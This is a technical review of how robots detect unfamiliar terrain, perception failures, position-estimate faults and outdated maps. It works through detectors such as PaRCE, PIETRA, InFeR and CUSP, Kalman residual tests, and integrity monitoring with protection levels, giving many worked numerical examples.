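Distance-based detectors work on features, the numbers that a network computes from an image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new input lies from the training average, in units of the normal spread. If the features vary independently, it is

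√(Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²),

where xᵢ is the new value of feature i, μᵢ its training average and σᵢ its spread. Suppose feature A averages 5 with a spread of 1, and feature B averages 2 with a spread of 0.1. A patch with A = 8 and B = 2 has a distance of 3. A patch with A = 6 and B = 3 has a distance of 10, because B almost never varies that much. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the most similar training examples, which suits training data that form several separate clusters.

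Both kinds of distance depend on the features, so if a network gives dry dirt and wet mud nearly the same numbers, the distance between them will be small. A large distance also doesn't mean that the robot will fail. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well such detectors predict when a robot arm will fail at its task. In one set of tests, their balanced accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. On a real arm, the Mahalanobis detector scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

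*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) compared detectors on images from a simulated Moon. The classifier was trained to recognise types of lunar terrain, and the unfamiliar images showed astronauts and equipment. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also gives the share of familiar images that trigger a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

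| Detector | Correct ranking | False alarms at 95% detection | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 100% | 0.0001 s |
| Disagreement among networks | 0.79 | 100% | 0.041 s |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 58% | 0.072 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 37% | 0.028 s |
| PaRCE | 0.99 | 8% | 0.030 s |

The familiar images in this comparison are those the classifier labelled correctly. Softmax confidence did badly because many unfamiliar images scored as high as the familiar ones. Measuring disagreement among networks was the best way to find mistakes on familiar terrain, with a ranking score of 0.93, but this result did not hold for new objects.

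### Rebuilding the image

PaRCE, the best detector in the table, is Pohland and Tomlin's own method. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on images of lunar soil and craters rebuilds those well but tends to distort an astronaut. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is called the reconstruction error.

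Most novelty detectors give only a yes or no, as *PaRCE* (2024), a companion paper, points out. PaRCE estimates a lower bound on the probability that the classifier is right. It multiplies the classifier's top probability by the probability that the image is familiar. If familiar images have an average error μ with a spread σ, an image with error ℓ is familiar with probability

1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ)/σ − z),

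where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v, and z is a safety margin, about 1.64 in these tests. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, an error of 20 gives 0.95 and an error of 26 gives 0.09. Even if the classifier is 98 per cent confident that the second image shows smooth ground, the final score is only about 0.09, far below the alarm threshold of 0.8.

A second version finds which part of the image is unfamiliar. It divides the image into regions, removes them one at a time and uses another network to fill each gap from the surroundings. A region that differs greatly from what the network filled in gets a low score.

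Pohland and Tomlin tested both versions with a simulated rover, which made ten runs in each of five scenarios, such as driving around an astronaut or between ladders. Without PaRCE, the rover reached its goal in 62 per cent of runs and hit something in 70 per cent. (A run with a collision could still succeed.) The whole-image score cut collisions to 4 per cent of runs, but the rover reached its goal in only 10 per cent. It backed up and turned whenever the image as a whole seemed unfamiliar, and it usually ran out of time.

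The best planner used the regional scores to discard only those paths that crossed unfamiliar regions. The paper's summary lists a 100 per cent success rate and a 4 per cent collision rate for this planner, but the results for the five scenarios average 92 and 14 per cent. Both sets of figures are a large improvement on those for the rover without PaRCE. In the scenario with a route around two sets of ladders, half the runs still included a collision.

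A simulated Moon is an easy setting for this method because bare soil is simple to rebuild. An autoencoder rebuilds the fine detail of a forest floor badly even when the floor is familiar, and it can easily rebuild a blank wall even if no training image contained one. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, found both problems in real recordings, where their autoencoders missed blocked paths with few visual features and raised false alarms on fine texture.

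### Falling back on physics

In evidential learning, a network outputs a prediction together with an amount of evidence, roughly the number of similar examples in its training data. A predicted traction of 0.9 with evidence of 1,000 is much more reliable than the same prediction with evidence of 1.

A robot that can detect unfamiliar ground can avoid all of it, as the earlier system EVORA does. This is often too cautious, since a robot trained on flat ground would steer around every ramp, even gentle ones. A ramp's slope is easy to measure, and basic physics roughly predicts how a vehicle will behave on it. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney et al., 2025) therefore has the robot fall back on a physics model when the terrain is unfamiliar.

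The physics model is simple. On dirt, traction falls in proportion to the slope and reaches zero at a set limit, such as 30 degrees, so a 15-degree ramp has a traction of 0.5. In vegetation, it falls with the height of the plants. PIETRA combines this with the learned prediction:

p = (n₀ · p_physics + n · p_learned) / (n₀ + n).

Here n₀ is a small fixed weight and n is the evidence, which a second network estimates from how densely the training examples cluster around similar terrain. Suppose n₀ is 12, the physics model predicts a traction of 0.5 for a ramp, and the learned model predicts 0.9 because it was trained only on flat ground. With evidence of 1, the result is 0.53, close to the physics model's prediction. If the robot had trained on many such ramps and the evidence were 1,200, the result would be 0.90. Training also pushes the learned predictions towards the physics model, which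 helps on terrain that is only slightly new.

In simulation, the researchers trained the models on the smoother parts of rocky terrain and then tested them on ten rougher maps. PIETRA had the highest success rate and the shortest times. A network that used physics only during training did worse than the physics model alone, which is good evidence for keeping an explicit fallback.

The real-world test used a radio-controlled car 33 centimetres long in an indoor arena of about 10 by 8 metres. The training data were ten minutes of manual driving on flat concrete and turf, so the tall artificial bushes and the skateboard ramp in the test were new. Each method made 20 runs. PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physics model alone four times. PIETRA drove over the bushes when they were short and took the ramp when the bushes were tall. EVORA made wide turns around both and sometimes left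 the arena. The physics model overestimated the grip of the concrete, which the learned model had learned from the driving data.

The difference between one failure and four in 20 runs could easily be due to chance, so the routes are better evidence than the success rates. A motion-capture system also gave the car its exact position, which a robot in a forest would not know.

The fallback works only when the physics model includes what makes the terrain dangerous. Flat, wet mud has a slope of zero, so this model would predict nearly full traction. Replacing a doubtful learned prediction with the physics model's prediction would then leave the robot just as likely to get stuck.

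The evidence figure may also be unreliable. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) tested several evidential methods with growing amounts of training data. The methods' epistemic uncertainty should have shrunk towards zero but stayed almost constant, even as accuracy improved. PIETRA may avoid this fault because it takes its evidence from a separate estimate of density. But it still has the weakness of distance-based detectors, since two kinds of ground with similar features will get similar evidence.

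### Compressing the image to what matters for driving

InFeR, first posted as Fare, builds the detector into the network that steers the robot. The network learns by imitating a human driver. One part compresses the camera image into a set of numbers, and another turns those numbers into steering commands. Training rewards the network for matching the driver and for keeping the numbers close to a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Departing from that curve is worthwhile only where it improves the driving, so the network tends to drop irrelevant detail.

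For each number, the network outputs an average μ and a spread σ. The novelty score adds up

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

over all the numbers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With σ at 0.8, a familiar input with μ = 0.5 adds 0.17, while an unfamiliar one with μ = 3 adds 4.5.

To set the threshold, Wang and colleagues measured how far the score rose above its usual level in normal drives that the network had not trained on. They chose a limit that a given share of those drives, such as 95 per cent, never exceeded. This controls false alarms on similar drives, but the score may always be higher in a new place.

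Wang and colleagues trained the system on 30 hours of remote-controlled driving, indoors and outdoors. They tested it on 180 ten-second recordings, half of them in new kinds of places. Half the recordings ended with a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or an obstacle moving close by. InFeR separated these from the normal recordings better than detectors based on density, novelty or reconstruction error. Part of the gain came from the score alone. An ordinary autoencoder did much better with InFeR's score applied to its compressed numbers than with its reconstruction error.

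They then ran InFeR on a four-legged Spot robot, with ten trials for each kind of failure. It detected every blacked-out camera, dead end and cluttered spot where the robot could get stuck, and nine of ten close moving obstacles. InFeR also marks the part of the image that raised the score, so the robot can turn away from it. With this information, the robot successfully handled eight of the ten moving obstacles, compared with five for a version that ignored the location and picked its response at random. InFeR also completed a 300-metre route through a plaza and a park without help.

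The trials triggered a failure after about eight seconds of normal driving, so they provide little evidence about false alarms over several hours. Compression could also remove a cue that matters later. If every training drive was dry, a wet sheen never affected the human driver's steering, so training does nothing to preserve that cue.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces many false alarms, because a robot checks so many images. At 10 frames a second, it checks 36,000 in an hour and raises 360 false alarms. Suppose one real hazard is in view for three seconds of that hour, or 30 frames. If the detector flags 90 per cent of those frames, 27 of the 387 flagged frames show the hazard, or 7 per cent. With PaRCE's rates from the table, that share would be about 1 per cent.

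Caglar, Panicker and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Behaviors in Dynamic Off-Road Autonomous Systems*, tested detectors that used a robot's tilt and heading to find slips, tip-overs and other trouble. On a small wheeled robot, their best method classified 73.5 per cent of moments correctly, but its F1 score was 0.167, against 0.082 for random guessing. The method flagged a fixed 30 per cent of each drive as unusual, although real trouble was much rarer, so most of its alarms had to be false.

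Counting frames is not enough, because neighbouring frames are not independent. The 360 false alarms might come from 12 odd shadows that each stay in view for three seconds. The robot would then have a false alarm about every five minutes instead of every ten seconds. That is more manageable, but requiring several alarms in a row, as Runwal and colleagues suggest for VLM monitors, would not filter out these shadows.

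Errors can also last for a whole trip. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers train models on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, while a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip. A model that does badly in that weather will keep making errors until the weather changes.

### Adding up evidence over time

A rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, distinguishes a brief spike from a lasting rise. It keeps a running total S and updates it with each new score x:

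S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

Each update subtracts the allowance k, so ordinary scores bring the total S back to zero. The alarm goes off when S rises above a threshold h. Suppose k is 3, h is 9 and normal scores are near 0. A single spike of 8 raises S to 5, and S then falls to 2 and 0 without setting off the alarm. A steady score of 5 adds 2 per frame and sets off the alarm on the fifth frame, when S reaches 10. An alarm based on single frames that went off at a score of 5 would also go off at the spike of 8.

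*CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) applied this rule to off-road driving. It learns to predict danger instead of novelty. The training data came from drives in which a person took over before the robot got into trouble. People often take over late, so three annotators watched each video and marked the first moment when continuing would lead into the hazard. A network uses the camera image, speed and planned path to estimate the probability pᵢ of such a moment in each of the next eight half-second intervals. The score is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), the probability that at least one interval contains such a moment. If every interval has a probability of 5 per cent, the score is 34 per cent.

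The robot was a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled research vehicle. Kang and Seo trained CUSP on 163 hazards from six sites and tested it on 142 hazards at five others. They set each detector's threshold from the first two minutes of normal driving at each site, aiming for no more than ten false alarms an hour. CUSP detected 85 of the 142 hazards, while the best of nine other methods detected 26. In 64 cases, the alarm came more than two seconds before the person took over.

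CUSUM accounted for much of this. With the same scores and false-alarm target, an alarm based on single frames detected 53 hazards. The choice of label mattered even more, because training on the moment of takeover cut the total to 34.

A person was driving at three of the sites, so there was no planned path, and the researchers used the path the vehicle later took. That information would not be available to a live alarm. The other two sites are a fairer test because the robot was driving itself. CUSP detected 44 of 61 hazards there, compared with 20 for the best alternative, so its lead does not depend on knowing the vehicle's later path.

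The share of alarms that are correct still depends on how often hazards occur. The test had 142 hazards in about three and a half hours of normal driving, and roughly 70 per cent of CUSP's alarms were correct. If a robot met one hazard an hour, with the same 60 per cent detection rate and ten false alarms an hour, only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Some rules guarantee a limit on false alarms. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses a martingale, a quantity like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It grows only if the recent data differ from the earlier data, and the chance that it ever passes 100 without a real change is at most 1 per cent. The method made no errors in 100 trials with a tilted camera and 100 without, but it needed about 22 time steps to detect the tilt. That is fast enough to detect a camera knocked out of place, but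 probably too slow to warn of a ditch. When Kang and Seo applied a related martingale to CUSP's scores, it detected only 16 of the 142 hazards.

### Strange scenes and dangerous ones

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should ask whether the whole robot can still do its task, as well as whether an image is unusual. In their example, a delivery drone's vision model fails to detect both a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. The bird is less familiar to the model, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a crash.

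Suppose a blue plastic chair stands ten metres to the side of a forest track. Any good novelty detector will flag it. The robot could then plan its route twice, once treating the chair as an obstacle and once as open ground. If both routes are the same, it doesn't need to stop. This check fails if someone put the chair there to mark the track as closed, because then its meaning matters more than its position. Handling that case requires something like a VLM monitor.

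Kang and Seo's results show the opposite case, in which a scene looks ordinary but is dangerous. One of the methods they compared used SALON's visual features to measure how much a scene differed from normal driving. At the site where bushes and tree trunks blocked the way, it detected 20 of 50 hazards. At the other four sites, where the path mostly looked drivable and the danger came from side slopes and banks, it detected 4 of 92, while CUSP detected 45. The ground at those sites did not look unusual enough to trigger an alarm, even though the robot could have tipped over or slid.

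Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from tests on images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged by how many wrong predictions it catches. They found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety. Dario and colleagues add that a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as one of several checks, alongside monitoring the sensors, the model's delays and the whole system.

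The system-level view can be applied most directly by measuring how well the robot is doing. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) compute an upper limit on how badly a robot performs on average under familiar conditions, measured, for example, by its rate of failed grasps. If the average over n new attempts exceeds the limit by τ, the probability of a result that bad under familiar conditions is at most exp(−2nτ²). Their robot arm had learned to pick up mugs, with a limit of 0.1. Three failures in a row give a failure rate of 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.9 and has a probability below 1 per cent under familiar conditions. When the researchers switched to bowls, the method detected the change on the real arm after three attempts.

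In drone simulations, detectors based on the network's confidence also raised alarms for changes that did not affect the task, while this method did not. However, it can raise an alarm only after the robot has begun to do badly. That delay is acceptable if the robot only drops a few bowls, but a vehicle approaching a cliff needs a warning before its first failure.

Predicting the effect on the task requires a model of what is dangerous, which may itself be wrong in a new place. Sinha and colleagues present their view as a research agenda and acknowledge that reliable methods for it are largely missing. CUSP comes closest, but at the three sites with a human driver it never detected more than about 60 per cent of the hazards, no matter how many false alarms Kang and Seo allowed. They suggest that its training data contained too few examples of the hazards it missed. A novelty detector needs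 no examples of a hazard, so it may catch some of the missed hazards if they look unusual. Because most of its alarms will be false, slowing down for a closer look is more practical than stopping each time.

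## Testing whether the position estimate can be trusted

A novelty detector would not catch the false loop closure between the two forest clearings, because nothing in either view is unfamiliar. To find an error like that, the robot has to predict a measurement from its position estimate and compare the prediction with the actual sensor reading.

### The residual test

Suppose a robot has driven under trees using only odometry, and its satellite receiver then gets a fix. The Kalman filter that tracks the robot's position predicts where the fix should be, but the actual fix is 1.5 metres further east and 0.5 metres further north. This difference is the residual, v. If the prediction is typically off by 0.4 metres in each direction and the receiver by 0.3, the expected spread of the residual in each direction is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 metres.

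The residual test turns this into one number,

d² = vᵀ S⁻¹ v,

where S is a matrix of the expected squared spreads, including any tendency of errors in different directions to occur together. The number d is the Mahalanobis distance that some novelty detectors use, here applied to the mismatch. If the two directions are independent, d² = (1.5/0.5)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 10.

When nothing is wrong, d² follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared bell-curve errors. In two dimensions, d² exceeds 9.21 only 1 per cent of the time, so a robot with a 99 per cent limit would reject this fix.

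If the robot had been under the trees for longer and the expected spread had grown to 1.5 metres, the same mismatch would give d² = 1² + 0.33², or about 1.1, and would pass easily. The test therefore cannot detect a fault of this size when the position estimate is already so uncertain. If the fix is wrong, the filter will still move the estimate 96 per cent of the way towards it and then report an uncertainty of only 0.3 metres.

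*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a detector that stops declaring new faults while the filter's uncertainty is above a set limit. This avoids unreliable fault reports but leaves the robot without a check when it most needs one.

To limit false alarms, the same detector labels a sensor suspect only after several failures in a row, and faulty after several more. For a vehicle leaving a road tunnel, *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the filter use the returning satellite fix only after it passes the test several times in a row and agrees with the map and the vehicle's motion.

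A sensor that gets worse slowly may pass every individual test. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests tracking a moving average of d² for each sensor. In two dimensions the average should be 2, and it rises to 8 if the errors double. But if the robot discards every reading above 9.21 before averaging, the same doubling raises the average only from 1.9 to 3.7. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against comparing the readings left after such a cutoff with the usual chi-square values.

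### When the stated uncertainty is too small

The test also depends on S being right, and in lidar odometry it often isn't. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) tested four widely used lidar filters on 67 recordings. Each filter reports a region that should contain the true position 90 per cent of the time, but for all four, the region almost never did. The reported variances were between a hundred and ten million times too small. In one urban tunnel, a filter reported centimetre accuracy when its position estimate was off by kilometres.

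The filters were overconfident because they count each matched point as independent evidence. One of them, Fast-LIO2, matches about 5,700 points per scan and assumes an independent error of 3.2 centimetres for each. About a third of the information applies to each direction, so the calculated uncertainty is 3.2/√1,900 centimetres, or 0.7 millimetres. The actual error on the recording in question was about 6 centimetres. Degeneracy, the lack of information that misled the tunnel robot earlier, does not explain the overconfidence, because the filters were just as overconfident in places full of distinct shapes.

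The largest errors affect the whole scan at once, as blur affects a whole camera frame. A slightly wrong sensor calibration, a timing offset or drift in the map shifts all 5,700 points in a scan together. The filter would have to count each scan as only one or two independent points for its reported uncertainty to match the error on that recording.

The residuals did not reveal the problem either. Their shared shift was only 4 millimetres, because the filter compares each scan with a map it built itself, which had drifted along with the robot.

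An overconfident filter can make the residual test reject the wrong sensor. Suppose the odometry is 1 metre off but its stated uncertainty is 1 centimetre, and a correct satellite fix arrives with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres. Then d² is about 11, so the robot discards the fix.

Rønning and colleagues propose comparing two filters running on the same data. If the filters disagree by more than their combined uncertainties allow, at least one is overconfident. On the easier recordings, the typical disagreement was 13 to 18 times larger than it should have been. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because an error both filters share, such as one from a common map, cancels out in the comparison.

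### Integrity monitoring

Passing a residual test does not show how large an undetected error might be. Pilots need that figure before relying on satellite positions for landing, so aviation engineers developed integrity monitoring to calculate it.

The alert limit is the largest position error that a task can tolerate. Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, cite a sideways limit of 0.72 metres for a mid-size car on a freeway. The error may exceed this limit without warning only once in 100 million hours, and it must stay within 0.24 metres 95 per cent of the time. The alert limit is therefore nearly six standard deviations from zero error, and few test drives produce errors that large.

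The monitor also needs more measurements than it takes to calculate a position. A satellite receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree, and with a sixth, it can usually find a faulty satellite by leaving out each in turn.

Engineers then list possible faults, such as one satellite sending a wrong signal, and assign each a probability. For each of these fault hypotheses, the software calculates how far the fault could shift the position without the test detecting it. The protection level is the largest such shift plus a margin for ordinary noise. The true error should exceed this level only with a stated small probability.

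If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system must declare the position unusable within a set time, called the time to alert. Saleh and colleagues give an example for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, with a time to alert of one second and an alert limit of 0.4 metres. A vehicle at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time, which limits how many failed tests in a row a monitor can wait for before raising the alert.

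For example, a robot on a narrow trail might tolerate a position error of up to 1 metre. It steers by matching lidar scans to a prior map and checks the resulting position against one from a satellite receiver. In normal operation, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The robot raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.65 metres, or 3.3 standard deviations, which gives about one false alarm in 1,000 checks.

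If the lidar position jumps sideways by 1.5 metres, the robot is off the trail, but the test will usually pass. A shift of 1.65 metres would pass half the time. The shift must be 3.1 spreads larger than that, or 3.2 metres in total, for the test to miss it only once in 1,000 checks. The protection level is therefore at least 3.2 metres. The trail allows only 1 metre, so the robot must declare its position unusable even though no alarm has sounded.

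The general formula has the same structure. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write the protection level as

PL = g·λ + k·σ.

Here λ is the largest fault the test might miss, measured in spreads, g is the position error that each spread of fault causes, and k·σ is the margin for ordinary noise. In the trail example, λ is 3.3 + 3.1 = 6.4 and g is 0.5 metres. Even without the noise margin, the spread would have to be below 16 centimetres to bring the protection level under 1 metre.

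Saad Saoud and colleagues turn the comparison into three operating states. The position is "nominal" if the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass, and "degraded" if the protection level is too high. If the bound is invalid, the vehicle goes to "fallback". They add that nobody should call a bound a protection level until tests have shown how often it holds, especially when the errors are correlated.

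### How often the bounds have held

*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a car with satellite and inertial sensors. The monitor considers faults in any satellite, any pair of satellites or a whole constellation, such as GPS. The team drove 22 kilometres on fairly open roads in Hong Kong and also used a recording of a 4.5-kilometre drive between tall buildings. The true error stayed inside the bound at all 1,310 one-second readings with a valid bound on the open roads, and at all 1,241 between the buildings.

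This evidence is weaker than it looks because the errors changed slowly, over roughly half a minute to two minutes. Hu and colleagues calculate that the readings amount to only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the drive and direction. When n independent samples contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 7 to 32 per cent here, compared with a target of one failure in 10 million.

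The open-road drive also had a shared error. The calculated position was on average 7.2 metres too far north, probably because the upper atmosphere delayed the signals from all the satellites. As a result, 79 per cent of the horizontal errors were more than three times the stated spread, compared with the 0.3 per cent a bell curve would predict. The errors still stayed within the bound because it allowed for up to 2 metres of constant error per satellite and included a margin for undetected faults.

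Hu and colleagues also added artificial errors to the data. In one trial, they made the measured distance to one satellite 30 metres too long and the distance to another 30 metres too short for one second. The test statistic reached 97 per cent of the alarm threshold, so no alarm sounded. The horizontal error was 9.6 metres, within the protection level of 14.1 metres, as it should be when a fault goes undetected.

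A bound on the position error can be correct but too wide to use. With a horizontal alert limit of 15 metres, the car had a usable position 88 per cent of the time on the open roads but only 21 per cent of the time between tall buildings. With a limit of 10 metres, it had a usable position on the open roads only 3.5 per cent of the time. This system would be no help on a trail with a tolerance of 1 metre.

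Lidar can provide a tighter bound. In *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) assume only that each sensor error stays within a fixed limit, rather than that errors follow a bell curve. They take these limits from the manufacturer's specifications and separate calibration tests. Their filter calculates a region that should contain every position compatible with the limits. It also carries forward the uncertainty in the map's own position, which Rønning and colleagues identify as the main omission from the filters they tested.

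On 24 public recordings from ground robots, a drone and underground sites, the new method's region always contained the true position. Fast-LIO2's 99.73 per cent region contained it less than 0.1 per cent of the time, in line with Rønning and colleagues' result. The best of the other methods contained it 69 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, but its position error averaged 12 metres on the drone recordings, compared with 13 centimetres for the new method. In a separate indoor test, the new bounds averaged 1.8 metres across, which would just fit a tolerance of 1 metre either way.

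The result depends on detecting degeneracy. When Zhu and colleagues switched this detection off, coverage on the five hardest recordings fell from 100 to 51 per cent, and in a long corridor it was zero. The guarantee also applies only while the sensor errors stay within their assumed limits. A few centimetres of range error are easy to bound, but a scan full of dust or a match to the wrong wall could break that assumption. The 24 recordings without a failure are good evidence that the method works in ordinary conditions. They can't establish a very low failure rate, because errors within a recording are closely related.

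For cameras, the evidence is still theoretical. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for an aircraft approaching a simulated runway, where a neural network would find the runway's corners in the image. They did not test how often the true error stayed within those levels. One kilometre out, the protection level along the approach was over 400 metres with four corner points and below 26 metres with 30 points.

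The method works badly with four points because they provide only eight measurements, two per point, for six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation). If one point is wrong, the remaining six measurements are just enough to solve for the unknowns, but if two are wrong, only four remain and the method cannot check for that case. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) notes that early satellite methods allowed for only one faulty measurement at a time, whereas a single bad image feature produces two or three.

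### One shadow, many faults

More points help only if their errors are independent. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume this, and that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. They acknowledge that this rate is not based on data, whereas satellite fault rates come from years of monitoring.

Suppose a robot uses 20 visual landmarks with this fault rate, and its monitor allows for up to two faults at once. If the faults are independent, three or more occur together in only about one image in a billion, so ignoring that case seems safe. But if the edge of a moving shadow disturbs eight landmarks at once in one image out of 1,000, the ignored case is about a million times more common than calculated, and the protection level would be far too small.

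*SLAM-based Integrity Monitoring Using GPS and Fish-eye Camera* (2019) notes that visual matching errors, unlike GPS faults, tend to cluster in one part of the image. Its method divides the image into patches of similar colour and has them vote, so the other patches can outvote a bad one. But if a shadow or reflection covers most of the view, the bad patches may be the majority. Repeated patterns cause a similar problem across several images, and *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (2021) treats them as a separate category of fault.

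Different sensors can fail together too. *IM-GIV* (2024), which describes a monitor for satellite, inertial and visual measurements, assumes fault probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for a satellite measurement and 1 in 10,000 for a visual one. If the faults are independent, the probability of both occurring together is 1 in a billion. In a forest, however, the same canopy blocks or reflects satellite signals and casts the shadows that disturb the camera, so the two faults are more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

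Engineers can add shared faults to the list of hypotheses, as Hu and colleagues did for whole constellations. Without those hypotheses, their monitor would have left uncovered a risk about 3,000 times the total they allowed, so it could not have produced a valid bound at any point on the open-road drive. A camera monitor could include "everything in the left half of the image is wrong" as a single fault. It would need a realistic estimate of how often this happens and enough good measurements from elsewhere to calculate a position without that half.

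A wrong map can affect every measurement at once and leave no residual, meaning no difference between the measured and predicted distances. Suppose a robot at position x measures its distance to a landmark at m and gets m − x. If the map shows the landmark one metre too far along, at m + 1, the robot calculates its own position as x + 1. It then predicts a distance of (m + 1) − (x + 1) = m − x, which matches the measurement. If the whole map is shifted by the same amount, even a thousand landmarks will give the same wrong position.

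*Radio-to-Pose Information for Gauge-Drift Correction in Cooperative Localization* (2026) measured this effect for a team of robots that used a map of how their surroundings weaken radio signals. When the map was shifted by one metre, the position error was 0.98 metres, but the reported uncertainty stayed below 0.2. A version that allowed for errors in the map's signal values reduced the error caused by wrong values from 0.66 to 0.17 metres. Its error with the shifted map was still 0.96 metres because it did not allow for a shift.

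## Detecting that a map is wrong or out of date

A shifted map can mislead a robot without leaving a residual, but the robot usually has something else to compare the map with, and eventually the two disagree. The chi-square test can show that a disagreement is too large to be chance, but the fault may lie in the map, the position estimate or the sensor, and the right response depends on which. If a tree has fallen since the survey, the robot should correct its map, but if its position estimate is two metres off, changing the map would add errors to an accurate map.

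### Telling map errors from position and sensor errors

Suppose a robot drives through a wood with a map of 20 tree trunks. Its lidar measures the direction and distance of each trunk, and the software uses the position estimate to place the trunk on the map. If the robot's heading is right, the gap between where the software places trunk i and where the map shows it is

gapᵢ = e + R·b − cᵢ,

where e is the error in the robot's position, b is a constant error in the sensor's measurements, and cᵢ is the map's error for that trunk. R converts b from the robot's axes (ahead and to the side) to the map's (north and east).

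Suppose a robot compares the positions of 20 tree trunks on its map with where its lidar detects them. If the map shows one trunk two metres too far north, that trunk is mismatched and the other 19 match. If the robot's estimate of its own position is a metre off, all 20 trunks appear shifted by a metre in the same direction. If its heading estimate is off by one degree, the shift grows with distance, from 17 centimetres at 10 metres to 87 at 50. A bent lidar mount that places everything 20 centimetres to the robot's right also shifts all 20 trunks, but the direction of the shift turns with the robot, so a shift to the east becomes a shift to the west after a U-turn. Mud on the lidar's window may create a false object that always appears two metres ahead, so it moves across the map as the robot drives.

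These patterns are less clear if the robot calculates its position from the same trunks. If it averages ten matches and one trunk is two metres off on the map, the calculated position moves by 20 centimetres, so the nine correct trunks have gaps too. The software can drop the trunk with the largest gap and recalculate, but this stops working if loggers have cleared half the wood.

If the whole map has shifted, cᵢ is the same for every trunk and looks like a position error, so only a sensor that does not use the map can distinguish the two. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes an early method for cars that ran two position filters side by side. Both used odometry, which one combined with satellite positions and the other with lane lines and road edges detected by a camera. Simple classifiers then used both results to detect whether the map had changed. Satellite positions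 can also be wrong, and an error of several metres, as on Hu and colleagues' open-road drive, would hide a map shift of two metres.

A robot can also check its map by observing the same place again. A new viewpoint can reveal a reflection, as in Tsai's depth filter, and looking again a few minutes later can distinguish a new wall from a truck that had stopped briefly.

### Comparing mapped space with measured space

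The most direct check compares the distance measured by each lidar beam with the distance predicted from the map. Suppose the map shows a fence 10 metres away. An echo from 10 metres confirms it. An echo from 15 metres means that the beam passed through the fence's mapped position, so the fence has probably gone. An echo from 6 metres reveals something new in front, but not whether the fence is still behind it. A beam with no echo is ambiguous, because dust or a dark surface may have absorbed the light.

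Before removing an object from its map, a robot needs evidence that it looked in the right place and found it empty. *SceneEdited* (Lin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to cameras. Anything outside the picture or hidden behind something else has to stay on the map, because it could still be there without appearing in the picture.

The software can also compare whole patches of ground. In one method that Lambert and Hays describe, a car builds a small map from its recent lidar scans and lays it over the stored one. It then compares the two maps cell by cell, checking the average height and the strength and variation of the reflections.

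All these comparisons require the robot to know its position accurately. If the tree trunks in a wood are 30 centimetres wide and the robot's position estimate is off by 40 centimetres, every trunk seems to have vanished and a new one to have appeared beside it. The software could ignore differences of less than 50 centimetres between the map and what the robot senses, but it would then also ignore a log that had rolled 40 centimetres into the track.

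### Learning to compare a map with a picture

Beams are little help with road markings, which have no height, so Lambert and Hays trained neural networks to compare the map with camera images. No public dataset of real map changes existed at the time, so they searched for examples in more than nine months of driving by a fleet of test cars. They released 1,043 recordings from six North American cities. Over 200 of the recordings contained a real change to a lane or pedestrian crossing.

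They also measured how often such changes occur. Of every 1,000 map squares measuring 30 by 30 metres, about 7 changed within five months in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in Palo Alto. A 10-kilometre drive crosses about 333 squares, so a five-month-old map would be wrong in about two places per drive in Pittsburgh and in one place every four or five drives in Palo Alto.

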